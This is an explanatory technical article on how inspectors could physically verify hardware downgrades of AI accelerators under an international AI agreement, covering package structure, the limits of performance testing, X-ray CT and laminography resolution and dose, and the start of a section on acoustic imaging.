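# Physical inspection of AI accelerators to confirm hardware modifications

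## What would an inspector be confirming, and why look inside the hardware?

An AI accelerator, such as Nvidia's H100, is a packaged unit of processor and memory designed for the heavy, repetitive arithmetic of machine learning. Developers link thousands of accelerators to train a large model, then use smaller groups of them to run the finished model (inference). Only a few companies can make these parts. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) note in *How to Catch a GPU* that the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC dominates the advanced packaging that accelerators require, and that SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron produce all of their high-bandwidth memory. This concentration is one reason researchers who want international limits on AI have often proposed controlling the hardware.

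An international agreement to limit AI could require a state to give up its accelerators or keep them under permanent monitoring. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out a draft treaty that takes the second approach. It would gather accelerators into monitored facilities, give inspectors continuing physical access to them, and forbid anyone to hold more than the equivalent of 16 H100s elsewhere. Another agreement could instead let a state keep its accelerators after a downgrade, a hardware change that permanently lowers their capability. The weakened accelerators could still do permitted work and might need less supervision. The other parties would then want evidence that the change was made and remains in place. Inspectors can look for that evidence in the hardware itself, using X-rays,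 ultrasound and microscopes, or by taking the hardware apart.

### From the circuit board to the transistor

An accelerator arrives at a data centre mounted on a circuit board, usually under a large heat sink. The board also carries power converters and connectors. The silicon is inside the package, a flat square several centimetres across that sits beneath the heat sink. A grid of solder balls on the underside of the package connects it to the board.

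Inside the package, a laminated base called the substrate spreads the connections out to the solder balls. The interposer, a thin layer of fine wiring that is often a slice of silicon, sits on the substrate. The interposer carries the processor die (a single piece of silicon with circuits on it) and, beside it, several stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Each stack commonly holds eight or twelve memory dies, with vertical metal connections called through-silicon vias (TSVs) running through them. Solder joints called microbumps, tens of micrometres (thousandths of a millimetre) across, join the processor die and the memory stacks to the interposer. Data travels between the processor and memory through the interposer, without leaving the package.

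Other connections leave the chip package. Circuits near the edge of the processor die send signals down through the microbumps, interposer, substrate and solder balls to the board. Copper traces then carry the signals to connectors that lead to the host computer or to other accelerators. Nvidia calls its fast accelerator-to-accelerator connection NVLink.

The processor die is the most crowded part. An H100 has 80 billion transistors (Ansari, 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*), with many layers of metal wiring above them, the finest at the bottom. Such dies also contain microscopic fuses, which are conductors that an electrical pulse can permanently alter. Chipmakers use these fuses to store identifiers and keys and to switch off faulty blocks.

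The sizes below are approximate figures for accelerators of the H100's generation and its near successors. Dimensions vary between products, so an inspector would want exact ones from the maker's drawings or from a reference unit, a trusted example of the same accelerator.

| Feature | Typical size | What a downgrade might change there |
|---|---|---|
| Circuit board | 10–30 cm long | Connectors removed, copper traces cut |
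| Package | 5–10 cm across | Lid or casing opened and closed again |
| Interposer | 3–7 cm across, about 0.1 mm thick | Memory sites left empty |
| Processor die | 2–3 cm on a side | Whole regions damaged |
| HBM stack | About 1 cm across, 0.7–0.8 mm tall | Stack missing or replaced by blank silicon |
| Solder ball under the package | About 0.5 mm | Outgoing link broken |
| Single memory die in a stack | 30–60 micrometres thick | Fewer dies in the stack |
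| Microbump | 20–40 micrometres | Joint between memory and interposer broken |
| TSV | 5–10 micrometres wide | Vertical connection severed |
| Interposer wire | 0.5–2 micrometres wide | Path to memory or to a link cut |
| Fuse on the die | About 1 micrometre long, a tenth of that wide | Block of circuits switched off |
| Transistors and finest wiring | 10–30 nanometres | Individual circuit altered |

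A circuit board is about ten million times as wide as a transistor, and no single instrument covers that range of sizes. An image that resolves 30-micrometre details will reveal a missing HBM stack and may reveal a missing microbump, but it cannot show a blown fuse. Sharper instruments usually cover a much smaller area at a time, so a nanometre-scale change is hard to find as well as hard to resolve. An image of one layer of an 8 cm² die, at 10 nanometres per pixel, would contain about eight trillion pixels.

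### Memory, links and circuits

Memory is a natural target for a downgrade because large models do not fit in one accelerator's memory. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) describes how engineers usually split a model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) into shards and place one on each chip. An accelerator with half its HBM holds a smaller shard, so the same model needs more accelerators and more traffic between them. A manufacturer could leave out an HBM stack, or a workshop could remove one from a finished package. A stack could also stay in place with its connections cut, and an inspector would then be looking for evidence a few micrometres across instead of about a centimetre.

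Removing the links between accelerators is meant to stop them from training large models together. Accelerators in a large training run must exchange updates continually, whereas a small group can answer text queries with little outside contact. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) bases one of its favoured proposals on this difference. Groups of, say, 128 chips would keep fast connections among themselves but have only a slow connection to everything else, enough for the text a model produces but too little for training. Network equipment, cameras and inspections would enforce the limit, without any change to the accelerators. A physical downgrade would instead remove the links from the hardware, at the connector, on the board, in the package or on the die. An inspector can confirm that a link is gone, but not that its absence prevents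 training. How much it would hinder training is open to dispute, because Ansari reports that startups have already trained models of up to 10 billion parameters across continents at ordinary internet speeds.

The remaining option is to disable circuits on the processor die: some of the arithmetic units, the hardware for particular number formats, or the controllers that serve memory and links. A fuse, a laser or a deliberate cut in the wiring could do it. The part would look the same from outside and weigh the same.

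These targets overlap with restrictions that treaty drafters already want. Of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare, five include limits on the bandwidth or delay of connections, and two include limits on the rate or numerical precision of a chip's arithmetic. What the drafters mostly have in mind, though, is control of a working chip. Scher and Thiergart discuss turning existing chips into inference-only chips through a combination of firmware updates, better chip security and operating licences, and they concede that a version able to resist determined adversaries may be hard to design. (Firmware is the low-level software that controls a chip's hardware.)

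An agreement would therefore have to specify the method of the downgrade, not just its effect. An owner can halve the usable memory by removing stacks, severing interposer wires or disabling a memory controller on the die. These methods might reduce capacity by the same amount, but they would differ in where an inspector has to look, which instrument the inspector needs and how hard the hardware is to repair.

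### The claims to be tested

An owner who declares a stock of downgraded accelerators is claiming that the downgrade was made, that it was made on every declared unit, and that nobody has reversed it. Evidence for one of these claims may not support the others.

To check the claim that the change was made, the inspector compares the unit with a reference unit, or with an agreed description of the correct modification, and looks for the expected difference. This is the claim that imaging addresses most directly.

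Confirming that every declared unit was modified depends partly on establishing each unit's identity. The outside of a component is weak evidence of its contents. *Infra-Red, In-Situ (IRIS) Inspection of Silicon* (2023), a paper on looking at chips through their own silicon, calls packaged chips literal black boxes with only a label to identify them. It gives the example of a survey that used strong acid to dissolve the epoxy on memory cards of the same brand and capacity, and found that their internal construction differed widely. A deceptive owner could properly downgrade a few units and present only those. Selecting units at random by serial number makes this harder, but Scher and Thiergart warn that an adversary may copy or swap basic serial numbers.

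The owner's claim covers only declared accelerators. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) divides chip verification into two tasks, showing that few chips operate at undeclared sites and showing that few chips at declared sites lack the required features. Looking inside the hardware helps only with the second, because even a perfect examination of every declared accelerator would not reveal unmodified ones at a secret site. Baker's standard is also weaker than the owner's claim, since it allows a few chips to lack the features. Inspecting a sample can support that weaker standard, but it can hardly prove that every chip complies.

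An image can show that the change was in place on the day of the inspection, but someone could reverse it later. If a workshop can solder a connector back in an hour, a clean inspection in March is little evidence about April, and the parties need seals, cameras or repeated visits. If a repair would require rebuilding the package, one inspection may remain good evidence for longer. How long depends on the type of downgrade and the owner's resources. The proposals assume a formidable opponent. Scher and Thiergart consider states that might spend billions of dollars to get round an agreement.

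Shavit argues that most attacks on hardware physically damage the chip in ways that would be nearly impossible to hide from a later inspection. This argument applies only partly to downgraded accelerators. Shavit's inspector looks for damage to a chip that should be intact, but a downgraded accelerator should already be damaged, and the violation is restoring it to working order. If the agreed change involved opening the package, every compliant unit already has marks from being opened, so those marks can't reveal whether someone opened it again to repair it. The inspector would have to distinguish the agreed damage from damage that was later repaired, which is harder and requires a good record of how each unit looked just after its downgrade.

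### Why the owner's performance test cannot settle the matter

A performance test would be far cheaper than a scan. The owner would run a standard workload while inspectors watch, and the accelerator might report half its original memory and a third of its original speed.

A test result gives only a lower bound on what the hardware can do, but verifying a downgrade agreement requires an upper bound. A low score is equally consistent with a damaged accelerator and an undamaged one limited by its settings.

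Chipmakers routinely use such settings. Shavit mentions that Nvidia used firmware to limit cryptocurrency mining on its graphics processors. Ansari describes a licensing scheme, from a report by the research organisation RAND, in which a processor drops to 1% of its computing performance when its licence expires. The report compares the scheme to Intel On Demand, a paid service that switches on chip features. The silicon remains intact during a lapse, and a valid licence would restore full speed. An inspector who tested the processor during a lapse would see a 99% reduction in performance but could not tell from the score that it was reversible.

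An inspector could also check the settings. Many accelerators accept only firmware that carries the manufacturer's cryptographic signature, and some can produce an attestation, a signed statement about the software they are running. These protections may be enough against most owners, but Shavit notes that hardware security specialists generally expect both to fail against someone with unlimited physical access to the chip, which the owner has. Scher and Thiergart similarly judge that licences relying on firmware in current chips are very unlikely to be secure against a state, though cameras and other tamper-evident measures might make up some of the difference. Built-in performance counters are no better as a check because, as Ansari points out, firmware can access them and their designers meant them for debugging.

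Testing is still useful, because a high score proves a violation at once, without a microscope. Inspectors also learn more by running their own software on units they choose than by watching the owner's demonstration. *Out-of-Band Power Side-Channel Detection for Semiconductor Supply Chain Integrity at Scale* (2026) describes how electronics buyers handle the same trade-off between testing and physical examination. Imaging and dissection give strong evidence, but they require specialised laboratories, skilled analysts and a great deal of time per device. Buyers therefore reserve them for small samples, high-risk lots and parts already under suspicion, and most organisations accept the rest on functional checks. A sensible scheme for accelerators would probably combine the two methods in the same way. Physical examination supplies the upper bound on capability that testing lacks, because firmware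 cannot restore a missing HBM stack. However, an image shows structure rather than behaviour, so it cannot confirm that a normal-looking circuit works.

### Physical inspection in existing proposals

Researchers who study AI agreements have recommended physical inspection for several years, but they have written much less about how an inspector would examine a chip.

Shavit describes one of the more concrete procedures. At the data centre, or at a neutral site to which the owner ships the chip, the inspector checks that its serial number matches that of the selected chip, reads its activity logs, and confirms that nobody has tampered with the logging mechanism. Shavit does not name an instrument for that last step. In a footnote closer to the downgrade case, Shavit suggests that chips for education or small-scale research could be exempt from monitoring if restricted connections kept them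 out of large training runs, but leaves methods for confirming how chips were connected out of scope.

Baker adapts the procedure in an appendix on how states might verify their accounts of AI chips. "Tampering detection inspections" would take place at data centres and storage sites, including soon after production. Inspectors would name a random sample of chips by identifier, and operators would give them access to check for tampering. Video surveillance and human informants would back up the inspections. Baker judges that these inspections, combined with reliable tracking of where chips are, could probably detect a serious violation at least 90% of the time. The estimate assumes that inspectors can detect tampering when they examine a chip, but Baker's summary lists secure, affordable and privacy-preserving methods of checking hardware among the preparations that still need substantial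 work.

Scher and Thiergart include the task as one row in a long table of mechanisms, where the aim is to make sure that chips "have not been modified in violation of agreements". They call this easy, provided that the chips are tamper-evident to begin with. Accelerators that left the factory without tamper-evident features don't meet that condition unless someone adds seals or enclosures later, which they list in the same table as possible for some designs. Elsewhere they suggest that international inspectors check a small random sample of new chips to confirm that the silicon matches the approved design. In *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024) likewise imagine inspectors at a factory checking a sample of chips for the correct mechanisms, perhaps midway through production. That stage is convenient because the package is still open, which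 is no longer true of accelerators already in use.

Ansari's feasibility taxonomy of April 2026, which sorts 20 hardware mechanisms by readiness, mentions destructive examination under physical inspection. There it cites *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage and colleagues, 2026), whose highest level of assurance, described as "treaty-grade", aims to detect active deception by an AI company. According to Ansari, that level includes destructive testing of hardware samples, short-notice visits, hardware attestation and continuous monitoring, and *Frontier AI Auditing* considers the highest levels "not yet technically and organizationally feasible". That judgement covers all these measures together, so it is poor evidence that taking a chip apart is infeasible; electronics laboratories already do that. Ansari rates physical inspection in general as currently deployable. The rating is reasonable for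 visiting a site and counting what is there, but it doesn't show that anyone is ready to verify the inside of an accelerator.

Two proposals do mention imaging or something close to it, but for other hardware. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) proposes "thorough imaging" of a random subset of sampled chips. These chips are guarantee processors, new security chips that would sit beside accelerators and enforce agreed rules, and they would be produced under international oversight. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), the monitored party would scan the monitoring devices that record data in a data centre, and take apart a random sample, to check that nobody had added anything to them. In both cases the examiners start from a purpose-built device with an agreed design, whereas an inspector of downgraded accelerators would start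 from a finished commercial product, altered after manufacture, whose internal layout the maker may want to keep secret.

In their survey, Koopmanschap and Barten sort the policies in eight proposals into categories that range from on-site inspectors and tamper-proof cameras to satellite surveillance and interviews. None of the categories covers imaging or dismantling chips. They merged related policies, so a broader category could include a passing mention of either. Still, there appears to be no published protocol for examining a downgraded accelerator, and most of the evidence on what the instruments can do comes from engineers who use them to find manufacturing faults and counterfeit parts.

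## What can X-ray images and CT scans show inside a packaged accelerator?

X-ray imaging lets an engineer look inside a finished chip without opening the package. A tube sends X-rays through the package, and a detector on the far side records how many arrive. Metal absorbs much more of the X-rays than silicon does, so the image mostly shows solder and copper. This works fairly well for inspecting downgraded accelerators, since memory stacks and links both depend on metal connections. However, it is difficult to get a sharp enough image of a large enough area in a reasonable time.

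### Metal against silicon

A material removes X-rays from a beam according to an exponential law, which the University of Sheffield's *X-ray mass absorption coefficients (Cu-Kα)* sets out:

I = I₀ exp(−μt)

Here I₀ is the beam's intensity going in, I is its intensity coming out and t is the thickness of the material. The coefficient μ measures how strongly the material removes X-rays per centimetre. It rises with density and steeply with atomic number, and over most of the relevant energy range it falls as X-ray energy increases. NIST, the US measurement institute, publishes reference tables of the coefficient divided by density. The rounded values below follow from standard coefficients of this kind, with X-ray energy in kiloelectronvolts (keV).

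| Material | Atomic number | μ at 60 keV (per cm) | μ at 100 keV (per cm) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silicon | 14 | 0.75 | 0.43 |
| Copper | 29 | 14 | 4.1 |
| Tin, the main ingredient of solder | 50 | 48 | 12 |

At 60 keV, a processor die 0.7 mm thick removes only about 5% of the beam. A tin microbump 20 micrometres (µm) thick removes about 9%, as much as 1.3 mm of silicon would. A copper TSV 100 µm tall, viewed from above, removes 13%, while the silicon around it removes less than 1%. A copper wire 1 µm thick removes only about 0.14%, which random noise can easily hide.

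Raising the energy helps the beam get through thick parts but weakens the contrast. At 100 keV, the same microbump removes only 2.4% of the beam. For HBM, Im and Cho (2026), in *Development of a High-resolution X-ray 3D Imaging System*, chose tube voltages of 80 to 120 kilovolts after simulations and reference experiments. The voltage sets the maximum energy, so a 100-kilovolt tube emits X-rays of many energies up to 100 keV.

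Materials of similar density are hard to tell apart in X-ray images, according to Semiconductor Engineering's *X-ray Inspection Becoming Essential In Advanced Packaging*. One piece of silicon looks much like another, so an inspector could tell a real memory stack from a blank only by the metal inside it. This kind of imaging also can't show transistors, because they are far too small and consist largely of silicon.

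### One view or many

A radiograph is a flat image in which each pixel records the total attenuation along one line through the object, so everything on that line overlaps. In an accelerator, one line from top to bottom may cross a processor die, a microbump, the interposer, the substrate, a solder ball and the circuit board. The image can show that a large object such as an HBM stack is missing, but it is much less useful for finding a broken joint between the fourth and fifth dies of a stack, because the joints above and below appear in the same place. For this reason, *Enhancing High Bandwidth Memory (HBM) Reliability With 3D X-ray Inspection*, an equipment maker's article in Semiconductor Engineering, recommends three-dimensional imaging of HBM.

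Computed tomography (CT) separates the overlapping layers. The scanner takes hundreds or thousands of radiographs while the object turns through a full circle. For each pixel, software takes the logarithm of the attenuation law:

−ln(I/I₀) = μ₁t₁ + μ₂t₂ + μ₃t₃ + …

The left side is a measurement, and the right side adds up the contributions of every small piece of material along the line. One equation isn't enough to locate the metal, so the software combines millions of them, from lines that cross at many angles, to estimate μ for each voxel, the smallest element of the three-dimensional image. An inspector can then view any slice through the package, including a horizontal slice through one layer of microbumps.

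An accelerator's flat shape makes a full CT rotation awkward. When the package is edge-on to the beam, the X-rays have to cross several centimetres of material instead of a few millimetres. The substrate contains broad copper layers, and a ray that enters one edge-on may stay in copper nearly all the way across, so almost nothing reaches the detector. Because these edge-on measurements are weak or missing, the reconstructed volume has streaks.

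Laminography avoids the edge-on views. *Laminography as a tool for imaging large-size samples with high resolution* (2024) describes it as an extension of CT in which the turning stage is tilted along the beam. The angle between the beam and the axis of rotation is 90 degrees in ordinary CT and smaller in laminography, so the rays can pass through the thin direction of a flat object throughout its rotation. *A square cross-section FOV rotational CL (SC-CL) and its analytical reconstruction method* (2024) uses this arrangement to look for defects in circuit boards. The tilt also lets the source sit close to one spot on a large board without the board's edge striking the source.

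Laminography gives poorer depth information because the scanner never images the object from the side. Features smear vertically, and metal in one layer appears faintly in the next. *LaminoDiff* (Liu, Shi et al., 2026) reports that this leakage can obscure which layer a feature belongs to, whether a vertical connection is continuous and where a stub of wiring ends. An inspector checking a severed link would want to know these details. Laminography may therefore be good for finding a suspicious place on a board but less suited to proving that a vertical connection has a gap.

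### Where the blur comes from

Most laboratory scanners magnify by geometry, as a hand near a lamp casts a large shadow on a distant wall. If a is the distance from source to sample and b the distance from sample to detector, the magnification is:

M = (a + b)/a

Yahyaei, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Design Guidelines for In-line X-ray Inspection in Advanced Packaging Technology*, simulated a scanner with a = 15 cm and b = 35 cm. The magnification is (a + b)/a = 50/15, or about 3.3, so a 20 µm microbump would cast a shadow 67 µm wide.

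The source is not a perfect point, however. X-rays come from a spot of some width s, and rays from opposite sides of the spot pass through the same point of the sample and land in different places on the detector. By similar triangles, they land s × b/a apart. The simulated spot was 10 µm wide, so each point in the sample spreads over 10 × 35/15, about 23 µm, at the detector. Dividing by the magnification gives the blur at the scale of the sample:

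blur = s × b/(a + b) = 10 µm × 35/50 = 7 µm

This agrees with the paper's reported resolution of around 7 µm. The detector's 3 µm by 1 µm pixels correspond to less than 1 µm at the sample, so the detector does not limit the resolution.

Yahyaei and colleagues set the source far from the sample to bring out the limitation, but the distance is plausible for an accelerator left on its board. A board 20 cm wide needs at least 10 cm of clearance to turn about its centre. In the same geometry, a 1 µm spot would cause only 0.7 µm of blur. But a smaller spot has to run at lower power, because the electrons that produce the X-rays would otherwise overheat the metal target, and lower power means fewer X-rays and a longer scan. Im and Cho put the usual limit for tubes with spots of a few micrometres at under 20 watts.

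The other design places the detector close behind the sample, where the source causes little blur. A scintillator turns the X-rays into visible light, which a microscope lens then magnifies. The scintillator has to be very thin to stay in focus, so it absorbs few X-rays. Gelb (2024), in *Advanced X-Ray Imaging Technologies For Heterogeneous 3D IC Package Metrology and Inspection*, calculates that a layer 1.4 µm thick, matched to a 40-times lens, absorbs 1.9% of X-rays at 36 keV and 0.2% at 80 keV. Gelb works for Sigray, which sells scanners of a different design, but the physical trade-off between focus and absorption is real.

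Even a well-resolved image has a threshold below which it is of little use to an inspector. Yahyaei and colleagues observe that the smallest visible component is about the same size as the resolution, while a defect is usually only a fraction of the component. They recommend that features be two to three times larger than the resolution. At 7 µm, that means features of 14 to 21 µm or more, so a typical microbump passes and a TSV fails. (Makers often quote the voxel size instead of the resolution. The voxel size is normally the more flattering number, because two features need more than one voxel between them to appear separate.)

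### How much of the package fits in one scan

A detector has a fixed number of pixels, so a sharper scan covers a smaller area. With 3,000 pixels across, a scan at 0.7 µm per pixel covers a width of 2.1 mm. To cover a package 60 mm wide, each pixel has to span 20 µm. A feature must span two to three pixels to show up reliably, so the wide scan would be good for features of 40 to 60 µm and larger. It would show HBM stacks and solder balls but would not reliably show individual microbumps.

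Covering the whole package at 0.7 µm would take a 29-by-29 grid of more than 800 scans, even with no overlap for joining them. At one hour each, that would be about five weeks of continuous scanning, too long to do for every unit.

A better plan is to scan the whole package coarsely, then take sharp scans of chosen places. An HBM stack is about 1 cm across, so one 3,000-pixel scan can cover a whole stack at 3.3 µm per pixel, which is sharp enough to show microbumps of 20 to 40 µm. An accelerator with six stacks would need six such scans. This plan works when the agreement specifies where the change should be and the inspector has a drawing or a reference unit. It works badly for finding an unexpected repair, such as a wire added in a part of the package nobody thought to examine.

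### The scans of an Nvidia P100

Yahyaei and colleagues include real CT images of an Nvidia Tesla P100, a 2016 accelerator whose memory sits beside the processor on a silicon interposer. TSMC assembled it with Chip-on-Wafer-on-Substrate (CoWoS), a process Nvidia also uses for the H100. The P100 is old, but its general layout is close to what an inspector would face, so these images are more informative here than images of a simpler chip.

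One comparison shows the same kind of cross-section, through the substrate and the C4 bumps, at resolutions of 1.28 µm and 0.7 µm. The C4 bumps are solder joints about 100 µm high that join the interposer to the substrate. They are visible in both images, with more detail at 0.7 µm. Other views from the 0.7 µm scan show the die, interposer and substrate together, and close-ups show the microbumps and the TSVs that pass through the interposer. CT at this resolution can therefore show the main vertical path that signals take between the die and the substrate.

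The scan could not adequately resolve the interposer's fine horizontal wiring, which lies just beneath the microbumps. Yahyaei and colleagues attribute this to the intricate structure of the area. The figures above suggest that many of the wires were too narrow. At 0.7 µm, the two-to-three rule requires features of 1.4 to 2.1 µm, and interposer wires are typically 0.5 to 2 µm wide. The wires are also thin, and the solder directly above them absorbs far more of the beam. An owner could cut or reconnect this wiring without the change showing clearly in such a scan.

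Yahyaei and colleagues also warn of beam hardening, a distortion that usually appears around C4 bumps because they are large and dense. The tube emits X-rays with a mixture of energies, and solder absorbs the lower-energy ones first. The remaining X-rays are more penetrating, so the second half of a bump appears to absorb less than the first. Because the logarithmic equation is based on a constant μ, the software reconstructs this difference as a change in the material. This usually makes solder look too thin in the middle and creates dark streaks between neighbouring bumps. An inspector could mistake a streak for a gap, or overlook a gap inside a streak. Comparing the scan with one of a reference unit taken at the same settings should help, because the same distortion would appear in both.

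The P100 images are examples rather than a test, and the paper doesn't report how long the scans took, how the sample was prepared or how often an analyst would spot a deliberate change. Its experiments are simulations at a much coarser resolution of 7 µm. Yahyaei and colleagues modelled a small region between a die and a C4 bump, put a defect in one microbump, and checked whether that bump stood out from the normal ones. They simulated about 40 designs, varying the bumps' height and spacing, the interposer's thickness and the density of the filler around the bumps. Each simulated scan used only 10 views.

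They then trained a classifier to predict which designs would give a usable image. Bump height mattered most, followed by interposer thickness. Larger bumps are easier to inspect, but chipmakers keep shrinking them, so newer accelerators may be harder to examine than the P100. The researchers also expect finer wiring and hybrid bonding, which joins copper pads directly without solder bumps, to make inspection more complex.

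### Scan times and current instruments

Sharper images need much longer exposures. Halving the voxel size would take about 16 times the exposure to produce an equally clear image. Each smaller voxel presents a quarter of the area to the beam, so it receives a quarter as many X-rays in the same time. A feature one voxel thick is also half as thick, so it removes half as much of the beam, and distinguishing this weaker signal from random noise takes four times as many X-rays.

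Published scan times rise less steeply than that, probably because operators bring small samples closer to the source, change instruments or accept more noise. The figures below come from equipment makers or their staff, who naturally choose successful examples. The HBM scans are from *Fast and high-resolution X-ray nano tomography for failure analysis in advanced packaging* (Dreier, Nilsson and Hållstedt, 2025), and Comet's *High-Resolution 3D X-ray Inspection for Advanced Packaging* gives further details. The other scans are Gelb's.

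| Object | Voxel size | Coverage | Scan time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small circuit board | 8.0 µm | 20 scans, joined | 12 hours |
| Solid-state drive | 8.6 µm | 25.4 × 20.1 mm | 27 minutes |
| Part of the same drive | 2.5 µm | 7.3 × 5.7 mm | 18 minutes |
| HBM stack | 2.6 µm | Overview of the sample | 30 seconds |
| Part of an HBM stack | 0.6 µm | Selected region | 75 minutes |
| Corroded bond pads | 0.37 µm | 1.08 × 0.85 mm | 8 hours |

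The HBM work is the most relevant. The 30-second scan was enough to check the alignment of microbumps and detect missing ones. The 75-minute scan resolved cracks and voids inside individual bumps, which were about 20 µm across, and software measured 1,275 bumps and 1,680 voids. The sample was an HBM stack, though, and a small object can sit much closer to the X-ray source than one surrounded by a package and a board. If an inspector could do the same with a complete accelerator, checking the memory joints would take minutes per stack.

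The intensity of an X-ray beam falls with the square of the distance from its source, so the laminography machine Gelb presents holds the board within 1 to 3 mm of the source, compared with 30 to 100 mm in a conventional scanner. Gelb shows a slice at 0.5 µm from inside an intact 50 by 100 mm board after a three-minute scan. The presentation also includes a three-dimensional scan of a complete Nvidia 1070 Ti graphics card. In another example, the machine examined 1,187 solder joints in under six minutes and classified 575 as unjoined, but Gelb's slides give no error rate for this result. An inspector checking for a disconnected link would look for a similar fault, a joint that looks present but makes no contact.

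Makers now claim much finer detail for some laboratory instruments. Gelb lists one with a resolution of 0.3 µm. The source maker Excillum, in *Metrology for hybrid bonds, microbumps and TSVs in advanced packaging*, reports 0.15 µm on a custom-built system, whose test samples included an eight-layer HBM stack from an Nvidia GV100. At that resolution the wider interposer wires would satisfy the two-to-three rule. Hållstedt, in *X-ray Imaging Breakthroughs for Hybrid Bonding Inspection*, describes individual bond pads in an AMD processor whose vertical connections are 1.5 µm across and 9 µm apart. These copper structures form a regular pattern, which makes them easier to image, so the same instrument may not be able to trace a single wire across an interposer several centimetres wide. *Using a 4-megapixel hybrid photon counting detector* (2026), however, finds that the industry still has no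 great option for fast, non-destructive, in-house imaging below 0.5 µm.

Several groups are trying to shorten the scans. Im and Cho designed an HBM scanner that uses a powerful X-ray tube and optical magnification. They expect it to take minutes, where conventional scanners can take tens of minutes, but list tests on actual HBM packages as future work. *AI-Powered Super-Resolution* (2025), a conference paper on HBM inspection, proposes a neural network that sharpens quick, coarse scans. This could be useful for sorting parts in a factory, but the sharpened scans would be doubtful evidence of compliance with an agreement. A network trained on ordinary stacks might fill in ordinary structure where the owner had made an unusual change.

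### Removing the heat sink

The metal that cools an accelerator blocks much of the X-ray beam. A copper plate 5 mm thick passes less than 0.1% of X-rays at 60 keV and about 13% at 100 keV. *DRAM damage due to X-Ray Inspections Post PCB Assembly*, by Gupta, Chng and colleagues at Intel, describes a milder version of the problem with thin metal filters placed in the beam to protect memory chips. Copper reduced the radiation most but made the images very poor, while an aluminium filter preserved the image.

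An inspector would therefore want the heat sink removed. On most accelerators this means undoing screws and cleaning off the thermal paste, and it also lets the X-ray source come closer. Some packages also have a metal lid glued over the die. A 2 mm copper lid passes about 6% of the beam at 60 keV and 44% at 100 keV, so an operator can probably scan through it with a higher voltage and a longer exposure, though the image will have less contrast. Removing the lid gives a better image but risks damaging the die, and it destroys any seal the parties have placed across the lid's edge.

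The board is a smaller obstacle. Desoldering the package would make scanning easier, but the heat could alter the joints the inspector wants to examine, and the owner would have to solder the package back on. Laminography is attractive mainly because it can scan the package while it is still on the board.

### Radiation dose, and whether CT is non-destructive

X-rays can change a chip's electrical behaviour without leaving visible damage. They knock electrons loose in the insulating layers of transistors, and some of the positive charge left behind becomes trapped, which shifts the voltage at which the transistors switch. Memory is a particular worry because the DRAM cells used in HBM store each bit as a small electric charge that leaks away and needs regular refreshing, and radiation can make the charge leak faster.

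Engineers commonly measure absorbed dose in rads (100 rad is one gray). Published limits vary widely. *Minimising radiation doses*, an older industry paper, lists damage thresholds of 15,000 to 50,000 rad for DRAM and 5,000 to 15,000 rad for flash memory, and says that figures in the literature differ by orders of magnitude. Microchip's *PCB Inspection Guidelines* sets a limit of 15 rad for two of its programmable chip families. This kind of limit includes a safety margin, so it is lower than the dose at which the part fails.

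The Intel study is the closest to the accelerator case because it tested DRAM mounted in the same package as a processor. As reprinted by SMT007 Magazine (2025), it exposed the memory in steps of 50 rad up to a total of 350 rad, three times the DRAM maker's limit, and a standard memory test found no errors at any step. Gupta and colleagues caution that reliability over longer use may still suffer. They also found that the dose rises in direct proportion to inspection time. A scan of several hours at close range could therefore deliver a far higher dose than a brief production-line check, and 350 rad may not leave much margin for it.

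Dogan, Alam and colleagues (2015) tested longer exposures in *Analyzing the Impact of X-ray Tomography on the Reliability of Integrated Circuits*. They CT-scanned 12 flash memory chips, first for 15 minutes and then in two-hour rounds until a chip could no longer read, write or erase. They also scanned two types of programmable logic chip and measured changes in speed. The older flash chips took longer and longer to erase and eventually failed, while the newer flash and the logic chips changed only slightly. No chip failed permanently within about two hours, the time they considered necessary to check for a counterfeit.

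This is moderately reassuring for processor dies, since trapped charge grows with the thickness of the insulating layer and modern transistors have very thin ones. It is less reassuring for memory stacks, because neither Dogan and colleagues nor the Intel engineers irradiated HBM, in which a beam from above passes through eight or more DRAM dies. Accelerator boards also usually carry a small flash chip that holds firmware. A sheet of lead can protect this chip, as it protected the other components on Dogan and colleagues' logic boards.

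Chip analysts disagree about whether CT is non-destructive. Most of the imaging literature says it is, because the part stays in one piece. The chipmaker NXP, in *Process for X-ray Inspection of Packaged Semiconductor Parts* (2021), calls X-ray inspection invasive and warns that it can shift a device's performance. In *Quantum Diamond Microscopy for Non-Destructive Failure Analysis* (2025), Bisgin, Garsi and colleagues examined two Apple A12 processor packages from iPhones. They left CT until last and classed it as destructive because it exposes the part to X-rays. The scan showed a crack at the site of an electrical short. Their company sells a competing kind of microscope, which gives it a reason to prefer the stricter label. Whichever label is right, an inspector who wants electrical measurements should take them before the scan, as they did, so that X-ray exposure can be ruled out as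 the cause of an odd result.

The total dose matters more than the label to an owner who expects the accelerators back in service. A single short scan will probably do no harm. The dose from annual scans of the same units would add up, so the parties would need to agree on a limit, record the dose each unit has received, and decide who pays if a unit fails afterwards.

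## What do acoustic and magnetic imaging show that X-rays miss?

X-ray images show where the metal is, but they are poor at showing whether two surfaces touch. A die can come away from the material beneath it and leave a gap much thinner than a micrometre, which barely affects an X-ray beam. Ultrasound can't cross such a gap, so the gap shows up clearly in an acoustic image. Magnetic imaging maps the electric current in buried wiring, which neither X-rays nor ultrasound can do.

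### How an acoustic microscope makes an image

In scanning acoustic microscopy, the engineer puts the package in water, because ultrasound at the necessary frequencies hardly travels through air. A transducer above the package turns an electrical pulse into a short burst of ultrasound, and a lens focuses it on a small spot. Some of the sound bounces back from each boundary between materials, and the same transducer picks up the echoes.

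The time an echo takes to return gives the depth of the boundary:

depth = speed of sound × time / 2

The depth of a feature below the die's surface is the speed of sound multiplied by the delay between the two echoes, divided by two because the sound travels down and back. Sound travels through silicon at about 8,300 metres per second, according to SMT007 Magazine, so an echo from the underside of a die 0.7 mm thick arrives about 170 nanoseconds after the echo from the top.

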